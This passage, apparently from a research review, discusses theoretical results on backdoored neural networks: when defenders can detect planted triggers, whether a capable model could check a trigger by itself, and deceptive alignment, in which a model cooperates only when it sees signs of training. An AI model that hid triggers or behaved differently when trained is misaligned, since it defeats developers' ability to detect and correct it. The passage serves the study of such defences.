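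Kaneko's result does not cover attackers who edit the weights, choose the random numbers, or design the training inputs using a secret. It also requires the defender to have labelled examples of the trigger, which a tester lacks when a search has found nothing. Even a defender who has recovered a rule, such as a signature check, might be unable to produce a trigger that satisfies it.

A capable model might also not need to learn the check from labelled examples. If it can already multiply large numbers or run code, it could test two proposed factors, and training would only have to give it a reason to do so. This argument is speculative, and none of the theorems settles it. A check done in written reasoning would also be easier to notice than one hidden in the model's weights.

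Christiano and colleagues take a position between these arguments. They study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to cooperate only when it sees signs of training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but they find it much more plausible that it would produce a model obfuscated in an informal sense, because people already find trained networks hard to understand.

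They also doubt that learning-based defences would work in that situation, since a similar learning process would have produced the deceptive model. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can examine the training data and the whole training process. With the obfuscated circuits, knowing one secret from their construction would make the trigger easy to detect.

Bogdanov and colleagues provide the clearest example of hard-to-find behaviour that nobody planted. Under their assumptions, honestly trained networks with a random first layer already contain very close collisions that no efficient algorithm can find. These collisions come from the layer's random matrix, so the network doesn't need to learn a secret rule. They are much simpler than recognising a cue and changing plans in response, and nobody has an efficient way to exploit them without a planted key.
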